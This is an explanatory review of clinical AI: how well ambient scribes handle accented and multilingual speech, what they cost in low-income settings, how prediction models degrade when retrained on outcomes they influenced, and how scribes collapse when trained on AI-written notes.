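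*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition models on African-accented recordings, including about 25 simulated consultations in Nigeria. Whisper's word error rate was 31.8% on these consultations and 2.0% on a standard set of English audiobooks. Accent accounts for only part of that difference, because conversation is harder to transcribe than reading aloud in any accent. On a standard set of recorded meetings, Whisper's rate was already 16.0%.

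The best model on the Nigerian consultations was Sahara V2, with 18.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 27.3%. Ashungafac and colleagues, who put the benchmark together, work for Intron, the company that makes Sahara. Training on local speech is still a plausible reason for the advantage. According to *The test African health AI keeps failing* (2026), an opinion piece in Kenya's The Star, Sahara's training data come from speakers in 29 African countries, and dozens of hospitals in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa use the model. The benchmark covers only African-accented English, so it doesn't show how well Sahara would transcribe a patient who switches between English and another language.

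Working out who is speaking is also harder in clinics. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) reports an error rate of 33.4% for clinical conversations, higher than for general speech, probably because the turns are short and quick. Training one system on African-accented English cut its overall error rate from 21.3% to 10.7%. The Groote Schuur scribe did well without a separate step to identify speakers, perhaps because an LLM can often tell from the words alone whether the doctor or the patient is talking. That is harder when a mother and a grandmother both describe a child's symptoms.

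In rural India, health workers may have only one distant microphone to record overlapping speech in mixed Hindi and English. *DASHA* (2026) points out that the usual error rates are averaged over whole conversations, so they can't show whether a system fails mainly when speakers switch languages.

### Sahl AI: Arabic conversations, English notes

Doctors in Saudi Arabia often talk to patients in Arabic and write the note in English. Sahl AI transcribes and translates these conversations. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, 2026) describes how bilingual assistants corrected transcripts of consultations in many Arabic dialects, and how the developers then trained the system on the corrected transcripts.

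At family medicine clinics in Riyadh, independent doctors listened to 55 real consultations and scored the unedited notes. The notes averaged 94% of the maximum score both for the 40 consultations mainly in Arabic (42.4 out of 45) and for the 15 mainly in English (37.8 out of 40). Accuracy was slightly lower for Arabic (4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.77 for English), but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06).

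These scores are encouraging, but 99% of the individual ratings were 4 or 5, so the scale could hardly distinguish a good note from a very good one. Research assistants made the recordings with a standard microphone, which a busy clinic might not be able to do. The study had no comparison with doctors' own notes, no formal safety audit and no separate results for each dialect.

Twenty-two physicians answered a survey open only to people who had used Sahl AI at least three times. Nobody recorded how many were invited. All 22 agreed that the notes were comprehensive, and 21 agreed that the tool was faster than their current practice and that it could help reduce stress or burnout. The survey therefore shows that some users liked the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool saved time. Six of the paper's authors work for Sahl AI, advise it or have a financial interest in it.

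Sahl AI was not connected to the EHR, and Saudi Arabia is a rich country. The study is evidence that a scribe can handle a language with little training data, but it doesn't show whether a poor clinic could afford one.

### What a licence costs where salaries are low

Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026) report in *Berta* that commercial scribes cost $99 to $600 per physician per month. Some are now cheaper, including Commure's, which the company advertises at $59 in *The Complete Guide to SOAP Notes* (2026). But a price that is small relative to an American doctor's salary may be a large share of a clinician's pay in other countries.

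The time savings at the five US academic health systems give a rough break-even point. Clinicians there saved 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or one thirtieth of their time. If a clinic could use all of that time, the licence would pay for itself only if:

monthly cost of the clinician ≥ licence price × (480 ÷ 16) = licence price × 30

A $99 licence therefore covers its cost only if the clinician using it costs at least about $3,000 a month. For a $600 licence the threshold is $18,000, and for a $59 licence it is about $1,800. Many clinicians in poorer countries earn less than $1,800 a month. The American figure may also overstate the saving in places where notes are short. US clinics can recover some of the cost by billing for extra visits, but a public clinic that doesn't charge per visit can't. It would have to decide whether better notes alone were worth the money.

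Berta is an open-source scribe, which anyone can download and change, intended to lower the price. Alberta Health Services, which runs public health care in the Canadian province, built its own version from it. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 emergency physicians used that version for 22,148 sessions at 105 urban and rural sites. Computing cost less than $30 per physician per month, which would lower the break-even salary to about $900.

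That estimate covers servers, storage and the LLM, but not the engineers who maintain the system. Physicians used it lightly, at about 14 sessions each per month, so $30 is roughly $2 per session. Fixed server costs probably account for part of that $2, and the cost per session should fall with heavier use. But a clinic with hundreds of patients a day can't assume its monthly bill will stay at $30 per clinician. AI Consult, which doesn't process audio, cost $0.04 per patient.

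Vaid and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the notes or the time saved, but they plan to as Alberta expands the scribe to 850 physicians. The deployment shows that physicians at rural sites in a rich country could use a scribe without a commercial vendor, although the results don't separate rural from urban sites. Those physicians had the support of a large health system that ran GPT-4o on its own secure cloud service, but they still had to copy and paste each note into the EHR.

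A clinic with no such backing could run Berta on a single computer with free models. This would avoid licence fees and keep the scribe working when the internet fails, though someone would have to buy and maintain the computer. Speech recognition is the weak point. Alberta used a version of Whisper, the model that missed most of the words in Kannada interviews. In Hindi, the best freely available model that Kumar and colleagues tested had a word error rate of 43.6%, more than twice that of Gemini, which runs on Google's servers. So for many languages, the cheapest scribe would also be among the least accurate, unless local developers can train better free models.

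### Time, burnout and patients seen

No published study appears to have measured how an ambient scribe affects clinicians' time, burnout or the number of patients they see in a low-income country. The Groote Schuur evaluation took place in a middle-income country and covers only the quality of notes. The Singapore study by Tan and colleagues timed consultations in a multilingual setting, but at a large, well-equipped hospital.

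About 15,000 doctors in South Africa have signed up for the scribe Heidi and used it in some 1.5 million consultations, its co-founder told Bateman (2026) in *Dr AI will see you now*. Heidi's developers estimate that it can save up to eight hours a week, and the developers of Nora, a South African rival, claim up to three hours a day. The average American physician spends less than three hours writing notes in a full day of appointments, so Nora's figure can't be typical unless South African doctors spend far longer on theirs.

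In the busiest clinics, a scribe could slow doctors down. Jaiswal and colleagues cite research showing that doctors in Indian government hospitals often see more than 200 outpatients a day, for about two minutes each. With 200 patients, checking each draft for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day. A doctor who now writes only a line or two per patient would probably lose time. A doctor who skipped the checking would sign notes containing whatever errors the noise had caused.

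A trial could settle this fairly quickly. The randomised trial of AI Consult enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenya within four months, so large trials are possible in busy primary care clinics. Hospitals already expanding a tool could run a stepped-wedge trial, as Wisconsin did. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is extending a government-backed voice prescription tool from two departments to the whole institute, according to webindia123's *BHASHINIs voice prescription tool moves from pilot to wider rollout* (2026). If its departments started using the tool in random order, the hospital could measure the effect on waiting times, patients seen and prescription errors.

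## Prediction models retrained on outcomes they have influenced

Hospitals used decision support long before LLMs, often prediction models. These models estimate a patient's chance of an event such as death or kidney injury from EHR data such as age, blood pressure and test results. Developers train them on data from past patients, using each patient's outcome as the label, the answer the model should have given.

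Models tend to lose accuracy as patients and treatments change, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists retraining among the usual corrections. But once clinicians act on a model's predictions, newer labels partly reflect the model's influence. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the term "outcome performativity" for this effect, in which the outcome depends on the prediction as well as the patient. Much of the argument about how this affects retraining goes back to two simulation studies, which describe opposite ways a model can spoil its own data.

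### A false prediction of death that comes true

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The doctors believe the prediction and switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the illness. The patient dies, and the death enters the training data as a correct label. The next model is more likely to predict death for similar patients.

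In this scenario, only false predictions of death change the labels. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the doctors continue treatment and the patient dies anyway, so the label is still correct.

The simulation used 31,269 intensive care stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained models on the first two years and updated them with each later year's records. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician followed the prediction, the researchers changed the patient's label from survival to death.

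The researchers tracked the false positive rate, here the share of patients who would survive with treatment but for whom the model predicts death. When clinicians followed every prediction, this rate rose with each update. When they followed only 50% to 90% of predictions, it rose much more slowly. A model the researchers never updated did worse than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated on the altered data.

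The researchers also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the growth for one type of model but not for another. However, the simulated clinicians' trust depended on the error rate in the unaltered records, which real clinicians would not know. In a real hospital, if a patient died after a false prediction, the prediction would look correct, so clinicians might trust the model more.

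### How the errors add up

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 patients would all survive with treatment. Each newly trained model makes new errors for 10% of the patients whose type still has correct labels. Every false prediction leads to a death, and the next model repeats the error for similar patients.

| Model | Errors learned from earlier labels | Fresh errors | False positive rate |
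|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 100 (10% of 1,000) | 10% |
| Second | 100 | 90 (10% of 900) | 19% |
| Third | 190 | 81 (10% of 810) | 27.1% |

If *f* is the current false positive rate:

*f*(next) = *f* + 0.1 × (1 − *f*)

The rate for the *n*th model is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which passes 50% with the seventh model and approaches 100%.

This requires clinicians to follow every false prediction and every affected patient to die as a result. The model must also learn all the false labels uncorrected, and the rate of new errors must stay at 10%. If only half of the false predictions led to deaths, and the next model learned only those errors, the error rate would rise from 10% to 14.5% and then 18.8%. In this example, partial trust slows the growth in errors but doesn't stop it.

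The illustration also leaves out the older, correct records, which can outweigh the false ones. In one test by Adam and colleagues, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new records. With 1,000 original patients, the rate was still 5.1% after 440 new records.

A follow-up study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), found that the frequency of updates mattered little when the researchers kept all the old data. When they trained only on a recent window of records, frequent updates did much more damage. This creates a dilemma for a hospital whose treatments have changed, because its old records are free of the model's influence but describe outdated care.

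Adam and colleagues call their work "a worst-case analysis", and that worst case would be hard to miss. If 90% of patients would otherwise survive, the model's false positive rate was 20%, and clinicians always trusted it, another 18% of all patients would die, raising mortality from 10% to 28%. A hospital would surely investigate before retraining the model several times. A model with a false positive rate of 1% that clinicians followed half the time would raise mortality by less than half a percentage point, which could be mistaken for a change in how sick the patients were.

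### When prevention makes danger look harmless

A useful model can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results die under usual care. A model raises an alert for all of them, and prompt treatment saves 20 of the 40. The records now show 20 deaths per 100, so a retrained model estimates the risk at 20%. If the hospital shows alerts only for risks above 30%, the alerts stop and deaths return to 40 per 100.

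In this invented case, the next retraining would restore the alert, but only after more patients had died. The loop can therefore correct itself, unlike Adam's, which reinforces itself. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses the problem mathematically and finds that when a risk score already guides treatment, the score that replaces it gives inaccurate risk estimates.

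Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this path with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They call a prevented outcome a label inversion, because the record shows the opposite of what the model predicted. They varied how often clinicians followed a correct warning and how often doing so prevented the outcome, and tested three scenarios:

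| Scenario | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| A mortality model retrained once after use | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A new mortality model built after a kidney injury model had been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Mortality and kidney injury models used at the same time | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of survivors who the model correctly predicts will survive, so it equals 1 minus the false positive rate. The researchers set each model to catch 90% of deaths, so most of the decline in performance appears as extra false alarms.

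The losses are relative percentages. In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), the 39% loss was a fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise false alarms among 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. This fall occurred when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48, and performance levelled off after two or three rounds.

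In the second scenario, using one model distorts the data used to train another. Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing the injury can also prevent a death that a mortality model would later have learned from. The New York training data had 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented the injury, the data contained 18 fewer deaths, and the new mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, the data contained 185 fewer deaths and specificity fell to 0.54. The developers of the mortality model might not know that the hospital had used a kidney model.

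In the third scenario, no model is retrained, but treatment prompted by one model changes the patient's condition, so another model's earlier prediction may no longer apply. This affected fewer than 1% of predictions when clinicians acted on 10% of correct predictions, and between a quarter and a third when they acted on 75%.

### How much of the loss comes from success?

Vaid and colleagues criticise the earlier simulation by Adam's team for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. But their own main results assume that in 1% of cases where the model correctly predicted survival, staff paid the patient less attention and the patient died.

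Even if neglect kills only 1% of the patients the model correctly clears, it could change nearly as many outcome labels as prevention does at the lowest success rate, 5%. In a group of 1,000 patients with 10% mortality, a model that catches 90% of deaths gives 90 correct warnings. If 5% of those warnings work, four or five patients who would have died are recorded as survivors. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also correctly clears 396 patients who would have survived, and about four of them die from neglect.

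Those four deaths would be especially disruptive because the patients looked healthy, so the retrained model would have to raise alarms for many more healthy-looking patients to keep catching 90% of deaths. The preprint seems to compare its results with a baseline that has no neglect, so some of the 39% loss probably comes from neglect rather than successful prevention.

### What a deployed model shows

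The best evidence from a real hospital suggests a slower decline. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn clinicians when a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain the model, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025).

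Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. Another 36 were alerts they had expected, so these may have told them little new. The researchers' simulation of retraining fitted the hospital best when about 10% of correct warnings prevented the outcome. At that rate, each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

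The difference from the New York and Boston simulation is larger than it first seems. The share of bad outcomes that disappear from the record is:

share of outcomes the model catches × share of correct warnings that work

For CHARTwatch, with the 70% detection rate used in this part of the study, the share of labels altered by prevention is 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%. In the lowest setting that Vaid and colleagues tested, it is 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, yet the AUC in their main example fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Prevention alone can't explain a larger loss from fewer altered labels, so neglect and differences in the data or models are more likely causes.

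The Toronto result comes from a poster about one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. It is also hard to tell from a chart whether a patient would have deteriorated without the alert. No published case appears to document a live clinical model getting worse because of this kind of loop. That is only weak reassurance, because ordinary monitoring might not detect such a decline. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also notes that the effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

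Real clinicians also trust predictions far less than the worst case assumes. In the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts. Most warning systems also prompt more care, so a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test rather than a death. But the responses the Toronto researchers recorded included a review of the patient's goals of care, which can lead to less aggressive treatment. The same warning system could therefore prevent some deaths and contribute to others if a false alarm led doctors to limit treatment.

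Neither loop can have much effect on some outcomes. If no available treatment can save a patient, a prediction of death doesn't change the label. Vaid and colleagues point out that a diagnostic model also can't change whether a patient already has the disease. But the diagnosis may still be missing from the record if doctors order the confirming test only when the model raises an alert. A correct diagnosis that leads to faster treatment can also distort the data for models that predict later outcomes.

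### Why accuracy checks can mislead

A model can look accurate while harming patients, even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die even sooner, which makes the model look better at separating good prognoses from bad ones.

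A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. If its warnings save high-risk patients, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. When its warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it caught) was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital that saw these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

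A stable AUC doesn't rule out the problem either. In the 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues found that the AUC could stay steady while false positives rose. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but more of them fell above the cut-off for predicting death. Running a model silently before launch can't reveal the problem, because clinicians don't see its predictions and so can't act on them. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) found little agreement on which measures hospitals should monitor when a model affects its own results.

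### Retraining less often

The simplest remedy is not to retrain the model, but in two studies this made predictions less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model for emergency patients had an average AUC of 0.875 between 2018 and 2023 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Quarterly retraining did no better, at 0.892. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) found that the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none.

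Both studies replayed past records, so the models had no influence on the admissions they predicted. The studies therefore show the benefit of keeping up with change but not the harm from a feedback loop. Staff decide whether to admit a child, so in live use a prediction of admission might lead someone to reserve a bed, which might make admission more likely.

Periodic retraining at least gives someone a chance to compare the new model with the old one before using it. An automatic system could retrain several times before anyone noticed a problem. Many models may not need frequent retraining. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital records in which models predicting death remained effective for more than a year after training.

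Design choices can also slow the damage. In Adam and colleagues' 2022 simulations, simpler models deteriorated less than large neural networks, which learned more of the false labels. Raising the cut-off for an alert also helped, although the model then misses some patients who need attention.

### Recording who saw a prediction

In *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid told Mount Sinai that health systems should promptly start tracking the patients affected by predictions. Without such a record, developers can't tell which labels to distrust. The drawback, according to the preprint, is that a hospital without suitable software would have to stop using its models until it had built some.

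An alert that a doctor saw may not have changed anything, because the doctor may already have planned the same treatment. This could have happened with many of the expected alerts in Toronto. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion immediately before and after they see the prediction. They consider this feasible only for a random fraction of patients, because it interrupts work. Asking beforehand could also delay an urgent warning.

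Developers could use the record to drop affected patients from the training data. In the 2020 simulation, dropping every patient for whom the model had predicted death worked nearly as well as removing only the false labels. But this discards most of the sickest patients, so the new model has few deaths to learn from. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, dropping patients did not fully restore performance.

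Colacci and colleagues tried a narrower rule, dropping only patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate. They found that this may help but can also introduce its own bias. Suppose that 100 patients have alerts, of whom 30 deteriorate, 3 avoid deterioration because of the alert and 67 would have been fine anyway. The rule removes 70 records to get rid of 3 misleading ones. Every remaining patient with an alert deteriorated, so the next model could greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients.

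The rule also applies only to cases where prevention succeeded. In the loop that Adam's team described, the false labels belong to patients who died after an alert, so the rule would keep all of them.

### Holding out some patients

A hospital could withhold predictions from a random group of patients and use only their outcomes for testing and retraining. The predictions would not have influenced those outcomes, but Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding them becomes harder to justify once a tool is part of standard care. The 2025 AI Consult study illustrates the concern, because a patient in its comparison group died after red alerts that the clinician never saw.

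Withholding predictions from only a small group of patients limits the harm but provides little information. In a hospital where 500 patients a year would deteriorate without the model's warnings, a held-out group of 5% of all patients would include about 25 of those 500. If warnings prevent 7% of deteriorations, as estimated for CHARTwatch, withholding them would lead to about two avoidable deteriorations a year. With 25 cases, the hospital could estimate a 70% detection rate only to within about 18 percentage points. A larger group would give a more precise estimate but put more patients at risk.

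A randomised trial is easier to justify ethically before a hospital knows whether a tool works. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, propose evaluating a model with data from both the treated and untreated groups in such a trial, which makes better use of the trial data. But a trial finished years ago can't show how the model performs after treatments have changed.

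### Estimating what would have happened

Causal modelling tries to estimate what would have happened without the model, while everyone still gets its predictions. Suppose that a model raises 100 alerts and 20 of those patients deteriorate. The alerts also led to treatment for 50 patients who would not otherwise have had it, and this treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 40 percentage points:

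outcomes prevented = 50 × 0.40 = 20

corrected share of alerts that were right = (20 + 20) ÷ 100 = 40%

Without the correction, the model would seem to be right only 20% of the time. Ansari and colleagues developed a method that uses the same principle, and in simulations its estimates were close to the true accuracy.

The corrected figure depends on the estimated effect of treatment. If treatment lowered the risk by only 20 percentage points, the corrected figure would be 30%. Estimating that effect from ordinary records is difficult because doctors treat sicker patients more often. Researchers must assume that they have measured everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome, which they can't test. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient, while many hospital warning systems update their predictions repeatedly.

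Adding treatment as an input to the model is easier but can make its predictions worse. If the sickest patients get the most treatment, the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimate for people whom treatment has just made safer. When Vaid and colleagues added a marker for patients whose doctors had followed an earlier prediction, the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

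Hospitals can at least test an update before using it. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist) reports that Vaid's team recommends simulating the updating strategy separately at each site. The Toronto study shows why local data matter. Without its review of 100 alerts, the hospital would have had to guess how often a warning changed the outcome, and different guesses in the simulations could have changed its decision about retraining.

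## AI-written notes used as training data

Prediction models can spoil their own training data by changing patients' outcomes. AI scribes can do so more directly, because their notes enter the record, which developers may later use to train another model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses "model collapse" to mean the gradual decline in performance that occurs when generative models train repeatedly on their own output.

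### Four generations of synthetic notes

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical text and images. They trained a model on real clinical documents, used it to generate synthetic ones, and trained the next model only on those. They repeated this for four generations.

The researchers trained each generation from the original base model. A single model trained continuously might have deteriorated from long training alone, which can make a model overfit or lose earlier knowledge. With a fresh start each time, the main difference between generations was the text they learned from, so a steady decline suggests that the text was the cause.

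One experiment used 790 notes from several specialties:

| | Unique medical terms | Different words ÷ all words | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 0.042 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 464 | 0.070 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 379 | 0.040 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 303 | 0.026 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 222 | 0.020 | 787 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 17 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words.

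In a separate experiment with 216,307 radiology reports, fractures, masses and nodules had disappeared from the sampled output by the fourth generation. Rare findings are the easiest to lose. If a finding appears in one report in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of not containing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), in which case the next model can't learn it from that set.

The way the researchers generated the text probably sped this up. They set the "temperature" for the radiology reports to 0.7, and any value below 1 makes likely words even likelier. Suppose that one word is 10 times as likely as another in real reports, and that each model learns its training text perfectly. Then:

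ratio after *n* rounds = 10^(1 ÷ 0.7^*n*)

The ratio is about 27 to 1 after one round, 110 to 1 after two and 14,600 to 1 after four. This setting may therefore cause some of the collapse, and generating more varied text might slow the decline.

He and colleagues also trained a model to write reports from 9,781 chest X-rays. They trained each new generation on the same real images, paired with the previous generation's reports. By the fourth generation, 0.9% of the reports were unique, down from 96.2%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

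Some of the paper's other X-ray results conflict. It reports that detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the last model reported pneumothorax in 95% of images while classifying 95% as normal. It gives the fall in an overall safety score as 55% in one place and 70% in another. The loss of variety is too large for these conflicts to cast doubt on it, but the exact diagnostic figures should be treated with caution.

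Finally, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They changed 57% of the text from the first model, which had learned from real summaries. They changed 65% after one round of synthetic training and an average of 88% in the two generations after that. The claim that the output was clinically useless after two generations is based on these figures, but even the first model's summaries needed heavy editing. By comparison, physicians at UC Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in a commercial scribe's notes, although that study measured editing differently.

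### When the vocabulary grows and the content decays

With 1,000 notes from glaucoma patients and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but most of the added words were irrelevant to medicine. Terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common, and names of drugs and procedures also disappeared. The researchers had used a setting that discourages repeated words, which may have led the model to produce irrelevant ones.

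These notes would have seemed to be improving if a hospital had judged them by the size of their vocabulary. The ratio of different words to all words can also mislead. In the 790-note experiment, it rose in the first generation while the number of medical terms fell by 29%. In an experiment with discharge instructions, the output contained more medical terms because it had become much longer, but advice on medicines, follow-up and warning signs fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words.

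Testing a model on recent AI-written text can be even more misleading. In another radiology experiment, the fourth model had an almost perfect perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, but 211.5 on real reports. A developer would need a protected set of human-written notes to detect this, and such notes will become harder to collect as more clinicians use scribes.

### How much real data is enough?

He and colleagues tested three remedies on radiology reports, using GPT-2, a small and very old language model. They mixed in real reports, generated more synthetic ones, or filtered the reports before training. The filter favoured synthetic reports that resembled real ones and real reports that were unusual, to preserve rare findings. The original model's perplexity on real reports was about 5.4. After four generations, the results were:

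| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports only, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

More synthetic text made the model worse at predicting real reports. Adding real text helped a lot, and most of the improvement came from the first 25%. But the model trained on that mix produced only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data. Filtering raised this to 93, still a tiny vocabulary for radiology. The researchers suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real, and found the most consistent protection at 75%.

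That threshold may not apply to a developer who keeps old data, because in these experiments each generation's synthetic reports replaced the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the error grows steadily with each round when new synthetic data replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed limit when all the data accumulates.

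If each round adds a synthetic batch as large as the original set of real reports, the real share of the dataset after *n* rounds is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 20% after four. A developer who started with 5,000 real reports would then have 25,000 reports in total. The largest synthetic dataset in the study by He and colleagues was the same size but contained no real reports, so its failure doesn't show that adding synthetic reports to real ones would fail.

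Researchers disagree about how far the share of real data can safely fall. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, argues that this share can approach zero without the error growing indefinitely. It also quotes researchers who find that models deteriorate unless almost all of the synthetic data is removed. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory counts only unlimited growth in error as collapse, so it would not count a scribe whose omission rate doubled and then stayed there, even though the hospital would have a worse scribe.

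Clinics also keep producing new data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses this situation, in which each model learns from a mix of new real data and its predecessor's output, and finds that collapse is avoidable if the new real data has enough weight in training. For scribes, though, it isn't obvious what counts as real data, since a signed note may contain both the AI's sentences and the clinician's.

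### What a conversation and a signature change

An ambient scribe drafts its note from a real conversation. If the patient has a fracture, someone will probably mention it, even if the word "fracture" is rare in the scribe's training data. The radiology text model studied by He and colleagues had no patient to describe and only continued from the word "Findings", so we can infer little about scribes from its results.

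But real input alone doesn't prevent deterioration. The X-ray model had real images, and the model that wrote discharge instructions had each patient's real diagnoses and medicines. Both still deteriorated, because nobody corrected the text before it was used to train the next model. The more important difference between these experiments and ordinary use of a scribe is therefore that clinicians check the scribe's notes.

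In the physician test by He and colleagues, the physicians rewrote nearly all of the worst summaries, so they clearly noticed the problems. The test therefore doesn't show human review failing in practice, although He and colleagues argue that it does. But the physicians had been asked to edit carefully, so the test also doesn't show what they would have missed in a busy clinic. At UC Davis, physicians signed about 15% of notes without any edits.

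A simple calculation shows how much the checking matters. Suppose that each new model makes fresh errors in 5% of drafts and also repeats whatever errors remained in its training notes. Ignoring overlap between the two:

next error rate = 5% + (share of errors missed × current error rate)

The error rate settles at 6.25% if clinicians miss 20% of errors and at about 14% if they miss 65%. It keeps rising only if they miss every error. These rates are invented, but they suggest that training on signed notes is more likely to make a scribe persistently worse than to make it collapse completely.

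The remaining errors would also be harder to spot. If clinicians corrected 45 of 50 obvious errors but only 10 of 50 subtle ones, the signed notes would contain 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. A model trained on those notes would learn to avoid the errors clinicians notice but repeat many of the ones they miss.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

A clinician's edit can be useful training data because it shows what the scribe wrote and what the clinician wanted instead, but it may include information that the scribe didn't have. If a doctor adds a blood result from another system, a model trained on the finished note may learn to write blood results that nobody mentioned.

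This may be common. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 de-identified encounters from an ambient scribe and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one clinical edit that the model's input didn't support. Several of the researchers work for Abridge. Their software flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher's review of 20 notes found that 80% were correctly flagged:

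0.57 × 0.80 ≈ 46%

With only 20 notes reviewed, the true figure could plausibly be between 32% and 54%, and notes that the software missed add further uncertainty.

Jeong and colleagues tested the effect on training by using an LLM to simulate edits to AI-written hospital summaries, based on the summaries that clinicians had written. They then trained three small models on the edited versions. The models covered more of what clinicians considered important but made more unsupported statements. Their accuracy scores, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.39 to 1.94, from 2.92 to 1.95 and from 2.32 to 2.14.

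Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this. In a small comparison of summaries for 10 patients, nurse practitioners judged the original model's summary better supported for 8 of the patients than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits was as good as the original or better for 9.

This filter checks what clinicians changed, so it doesn't remove errors they left alone. In a scribe, it could even restore an error that a clinician had corrected. Suppose the speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", and the doctor corrects the draft. The transcript still contains the wrong dose, so a filter that relies on it could treat the correction as unsupported and change the dose back to fifty.

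Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that clinicians mostly deleted and reorganised text, so many edits aren't corrections. A small group changed very little. If the clinicians who check least also use the scribe most, their notes will make up a large share of the training data. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting the number of notes from each clinician.

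### AI-written notes can mislead a locked model too

AI-written text can affect later notes even if nobody uses it for training, because another model may read the record. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted AI-written summaries into the records of 300 hospital patients and had other models summarise each stay. When AI text made up half of the record, the main model's summaries were rated 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the added text was copied from earlier human notes. Having an AI reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the problem seems to be the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

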